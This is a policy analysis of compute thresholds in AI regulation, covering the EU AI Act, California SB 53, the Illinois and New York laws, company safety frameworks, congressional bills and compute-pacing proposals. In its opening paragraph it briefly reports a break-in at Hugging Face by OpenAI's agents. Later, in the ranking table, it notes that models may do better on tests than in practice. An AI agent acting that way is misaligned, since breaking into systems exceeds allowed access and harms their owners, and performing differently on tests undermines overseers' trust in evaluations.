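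A scientific panel can alert the European Commission to a model that developers have not reported. The panel is new and first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the Commission's announcement *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Incident reports could also draw attention to a model. However, Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents but may not cover future incidents.

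The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements as a reason. It must first consult national experts. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by three more, according to the European Commission's *Article 97* page. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 2.4 during a six-month wait.

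A larger gap has built up since the Act entered into force in August 2024. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls sixfold a year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations then would need about 1.5 × 10²³ in December 2026. At 1.9-fold a year, Patel and Han's figure for published pretraining methods, it would need 2.2 × 10²⁴. The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but the threshold in the consolidated text of 27 July is still 10²⁵ operations.

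### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A model pretrained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations is below the threshold, but another 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning would raise its total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the law would then cover it.

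Anyone who has trained or begun training a frontier model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has more duties. It must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The revenue test exempts small companies from these extra duties, along with any laboratory that is funded by investors and has no product to sell.

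SB 53 places most of these duties on the company but defines them in terms of its frontier models. A large company might have trained one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and later a stronger one with 5 × 10²⁵. It would still be a large frontier developer and would have to keep its framework, but the framework wouldn't have to cover the stronger model. The company could also release that model without the transparency report required for a new frontier model. It would have to report critical safety incidents involving the older model within 15 days, but the law only encourages it to report those involving the stronger one.

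Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed a similar law on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The state Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same compute and revenue thresholds. It adds a yearly independent audit from 2028 and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours.

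The Illinois bill protects employees who report a serious danger from a "catastrophic risk", but it defines that term as a risk from a frontier model. An employee who warned of the same danger from a stronger model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would have to rely on other laws.

| Law | Duties the company keeps because of its older model | Duties for the stronger model below the threshold | If the company has never crossed the threshold |
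|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those for the older model | All systemic-risk duties, if the model has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it | The same test applies to the new model |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, yearly review, risk summaries | No transparency report or incident reports | No frontier duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus yearly audits from 2028 | No transparency report or incident reports, and audits need not cover it | No frontier duties |

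New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company is based. Illinois legislators borrowed many of their core obligations from California and New York. New York also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so a more capable model trained with fewer operations probably escapes its duties too.

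The table's last column may matter most in the long run if Kaplan is right that a developer could stay at the frontier without a single run of 10²⁶ operations. Such a company could have billions of dollars in revenue and the most capable model in the world, and none of the three states would count it as a frontier developer. The preamble to California's SB 53 says that new legislation may be necessary if models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier come to pose catastrophic risks. It doesn't mention that models at the frontier could fall below the threshold.

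California's Legislature must adopt any change to the state's threshold, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In Illinois, the responsible agency can likewise only recommend changes, and its first report is due by January 2029.

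### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the best-developed case for compute thresholds. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, so they argue that regulators should use it only as an initial filter to decide which models need a closer look, and rely on evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs. As a filter, they argue, compute has a combination of advantages that no other metric has. A developer can estimate it before training, and a company that rents out chips can verify it without learning trade secrets. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so a high threshold exempts small developers.

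Sara Hooker (2024) questioned whether training compute tracks risk at all and warned that compute thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, because existing rules mostly use them to trigger notification and testing. They also expect efficiency improvements to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

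The claim about early measurement has held up fairly well, though counting compute has become harder. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute and at most about 14 per cent in the large models they knew of. Reinforcement learning has since grown much faster than pretraining, so the EU and California made the better choice by counting both. The drawback is that a developer may not know until late in development whether its model will cross the threshold.

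Verification requires access to the records. A regulator with the legal right to see invoices or chip logs would not have to guess the way outsiders did about Anthropic's models.

The evidence from 2026 most weakens the link between training compute and danger. Misses matter more than false alarms in a first filter, because a later evaluation will clear the harmless models it flags, but nobody examines the models it doesn't flag. The states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier. Hooker was right about thresholds becoming obsolete, at least at that level. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations holds up better, because it would still catch any of those models trained with more compute than that.

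A weaker form of Heim and Koessler's argument still holds. A regulator who wants to know about a model before training still has to rely on the developer's inputs, but the compute for one run may no longer be the best input to use. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* finds that better efficiency lets more developers reach any given capability but also improves what the biggest spenders can achieve, so they can keep reaching new capabilities first. If they spend their compute on thousands of experiments instead of one enormous run, a regulator can identify them by their total research compute even when the size of their largest run does not set them apart.

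Inference is a separate problem because letting a model think longer doesn't add to its training compute. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that rapid growth in inference after release could undermine rules based on training compute. The effects are harder to predict if developers use the extra inference during training, for example to generate better answers to train the next model on. SB 53 counts compute used for reinforcement learning, so it should cover some of the inference done during training, but its definition doesn't include the compute customers use to run a finished model.

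### How many models the thresholds will cover

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. The forecast starts from the total compute available for AI and assumes that it will grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of 3.4-fold, from a detailed model of chip supply, and 6.3-fold, from the historical growth in training compute.

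They then assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of total compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. To divide this compute among models of different sizes, they used the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90 per cent of training compute.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 per cent interval |
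|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Under this forecast, each year adds more models above the thresholds than the year before. The people drafting the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Fifteen providers would need to average 11 models each to account for 165 models. That is possible for a company that releases a new version every few months, but the Commission would still have far more models to examine than one would expect from the number of providers.

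The count only approximates the number of models the Act covers. Kumar and Manning note that the EU rules don't apply to models available only outside the EU, and may not apply to image and video generators. But their data include only notable models, so they may have missed some large ones, and companies that modify an existing model could also acquire duties.

Anthropic's disclosure gives a more basic reason to doubt the forecast. If developers put a growing share of their compute into experiments and keep individual runs small, fewer models will cross 10²⁶ operations than the 2017 to 2023 pattern implies. In 2026, Crowell & Moring wrote that only a handful of models had crossed that threshold and cited a projection of about 30 by 2027. A low count would mean less work for regulators, but it would not show that few models were dangerous.

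A relative threshold would keep regulators' workload stable. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a rule covering every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with an interval from 6 to 35. The threshold would rise with the largest training run, so regulators would not have to keep raising it themselves.

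A relative threshold solves the problem of covering too many models but is more likely to miss efficient ones. If one company completed a run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would rise to 4 × 10²⁶, and a rival's model that had reached the same capability with 5 × 10²⁵ would fall further below it than before. Developers would also have to know the size of the largest run anywhere, which its owner may keep secret. A relative threshold suits a regulator with limited staff better than one who fears that dangerous capabilities are coming to require less compute.

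### Company frameworks and bills before Congress

AI companies' early safety frameworks used effective compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised new tests after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, also from 2023, called for them after a twofold increase. In its 2024 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to run them after every sixfold increase.

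If effective compute grows 27-fold a year, these multiples mean testing every 2.5, 5 and 6.5 months. The schedule depends on efficiency gains, which are hard to measure. The small pretraining runs and Meta's model families give estimates ranging from 1.9-fold to 20-fold a year. Anthropic's fourfold step would take about eight months at the lowest estimate and four at the highest. A company that underestimated its own gains would test too late.

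The companies have since put more weight on capability thresholds, which describe an ability and the safeguards it requires. For example, OpenAI's 2025 revision requires safeguards before the company releases a model that could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. Such a threshold means the same thing regardless of how much compute the model took, but it can still fail if the tests miss the ability.

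The greater weakness is that each company sets its own capability thresholds. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe their thresholds but doesn't prescribe any. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore loosen a capability threshold much faster than California's legislators can tighten the compute threshold.

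*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress in December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, so their main variable is what evaluators find a model can do. Schiff's bill would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

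Evaluations make these bills less dependent on compute, but a regulator can only evaluate the models it knows about. If the regulator used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as advanced, its rule would have the same gap as the state laws. Limits on the growth of capability would also require a measure of capability, and the existing indices give different growth rates.

### Agreements based on chips and clusters

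Proposals for international agreements often rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a few suppliers make the advanced chips and a large data centre is hard to hide. Heim and Koessler note that a 2023 US executive order also covered clusters, requiring companies to report those above a certain number of operations per second, whether or not they used them for training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

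As training methods improve, inspectors need to find smaller clusters. A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40 per cent of their top speed. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer with the best methods could match that model three years later with about 150 chips. Inspectors can find a building with 32,000 chips, but 150 would fit in a few rooms and be harder to find.

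Someone who already has a model's parameters needs an even smaller cluster to run it. Research that produces new capabilities is harder to hide, because Anthropic and its rivals use enormous amounts of compute for experiments. Cluster monitoring is therefore better suited to slowing the leading companies than to stopping others from recreating what those companies have already built.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, regardless of the size of any one training run. They define capabilities research as work with any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This includes experimenting on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and using AI internally to help with either.

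Each company would first log every job it runs, including the chip-hours, the type of chip, the person or account responsible, and the code or model involved. It would convert the different chips into a common unit and estimate how many stood idle. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company might publish the result every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capabilities work. A third-party auditor would check the disclosure.

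In Dean and Larsen's illustration, pacing cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute and raises the share that serves customers to 51 per cent. Under Greenblatt's formula for software progress, this 3.3-fold cut in capabilities compute would slow progress to about 58 per cent of its former pace if labour stayed the same. The slowdown could be larger, because AI systems supply part of the labour and need compute to do it.

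A limit on the share of compute used for capabilities research would weaken as the company grew. If the company's total compute quadrupled every year, capabilities research held to 20 per cent would return to its earlier amount of compute after about ten months. The limit would have to fall over time or come with a ceiling on the absolute amount.

Companies could also get around the limit by doing research on someone else's computers or by describing capabilities work as safety work. Dean and Larsen think both could happen without deliberate deception, and concede that their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown. They estimate that extra auditing could keep the error within about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a reported share of 20 per cent could actually be 26 per cent, almost a third more than the limit allows.

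The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a blunter option, a temporary pause that would require companies to spend all their compute on inference. Nobody would then need to decide which experiments count as capabilities research. Taken literally, this would also stop training runs for safety research. Pachocki's limits on pretraining loss would also avoid classifying research, but they leave reinforcement learning uncapped.

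### Ranking the mechanisms, and possible repairs

The table lists the mechanisms from most to least exposed to their variable decoupling from capability. The state laws come first because their variable has already decoupled, they have no alternative test, and only legislators can change the threshold.

| Mechanism | Variable and level | What it triggers | How it decouples | Who can change it, and how fast |
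|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Training compute above 10²⁶; revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Safety frameworks, incident reports; audits in Illinois | Efficient training keeps the strongest models below the threshold | State legislatures, by passing a new law |
| International cluster monitoring | Number or total speed of chips in one place | Inspection or limits on use | Dangerous models need fewer chips | The countries in the agreement, probably by negotiation |
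| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10²⁵, or capability, or designation by the Commission | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Efficient models escape the presumption and the Commission fails to notice them | The Commission; three to six months after it adopts a change |
| Dean and Larsen's proposal | Share of compute for capabilities research; 20 per cent in their example | A slower pace of research | Total compute grows, or companies mislabel research | Whoever sets the limit; companies could report every two weeks |
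| Bills before Congress | Results of government evaluations | Power to block a model | Tests miss an ability, or the regulator never sees the model | Congress or the new regulator |
| Company frameworks | Capability thresholds that each company chooses | Safeguards before release or internal use | Tests miss an ability or models do better on tests than in practice | The company, which in California must publish changes within 30 days |

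This ranking compares the variables, not how well each mechanism protects people. Company frameworks come last because they refer directly to dangerous abilities, but a company under commercial pressure can rewrite its own framework. A binding law that uses a poor variable may still protect people better than a well-chosen threshold that nobody enforces.

The simplest fix is to lower the states' threshold to 10²⁵ operations. This would immediately cover efficient models and match the EU's threshold. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, it would also raise the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2028 from 81 to 165. The rule would reach much smaller companies, since at a rental price of $2 an hour for each H100, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million and a run of 10²⁵ about $14 million. The revenue test would still spare these companies the heaviest duties.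 If efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold would delay the same problem by only about 15 months.

Heim and Koessler note that a threshold may also need to rise. Regulators might learn that models of a certain size are harmless, or society might become better at resisting attacks. An agency with the power to revise the number could respond to such evidence faster than a legislature, as the Attorney General could have done under the earlier draft of SB 53. But developers would have less certainty, and a future official could use the same power to weaken the rule.

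Adding a capability test would deal with efficient models more directly. A study for the Commission, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes combining several benchmarks into one score, with weights that reflect how results vary together across models. A model would qualify if its score reached a level based on a reference model the regulator chose. This would give the EU's capability route a numerical threshold. But OpenAI's o1 already scored 95 per cent on one of the suggested benchmarks, the hardest level of MATH, so officials would have to keep replacing the tests. They would also learn a model's score only after it had been trained.

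User numbers could complement either variable. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Commission, develops a way to measure how widely people use a model and considers harms that grow with use, such as a biased model affecting many people at once. Measuring reach would help identify risks from failures of popular agents, but it would not have identified Claude Mythos Preview as a risk, because that model had very few users at first.

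States could also close much of the gap without choosing a new variable for models. Once a company qualified as a large frontier developer, its duties could cover its most capable models, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. The definition of a large frontier developer could use total spending on AI research and development, so that it included companies that had never trained a model above 10²⁶ operations. Large companies would then have to assess more models, including some harmless ones, and the law would still not cover a small group with a dangerous model.

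SB 53 makes such a change somewhat harder to recommend. The Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it. All three favour training compute over capability tests. Research spending also meets them fairly well, because a company knows its budget in advance and auditors already examine its accounts.
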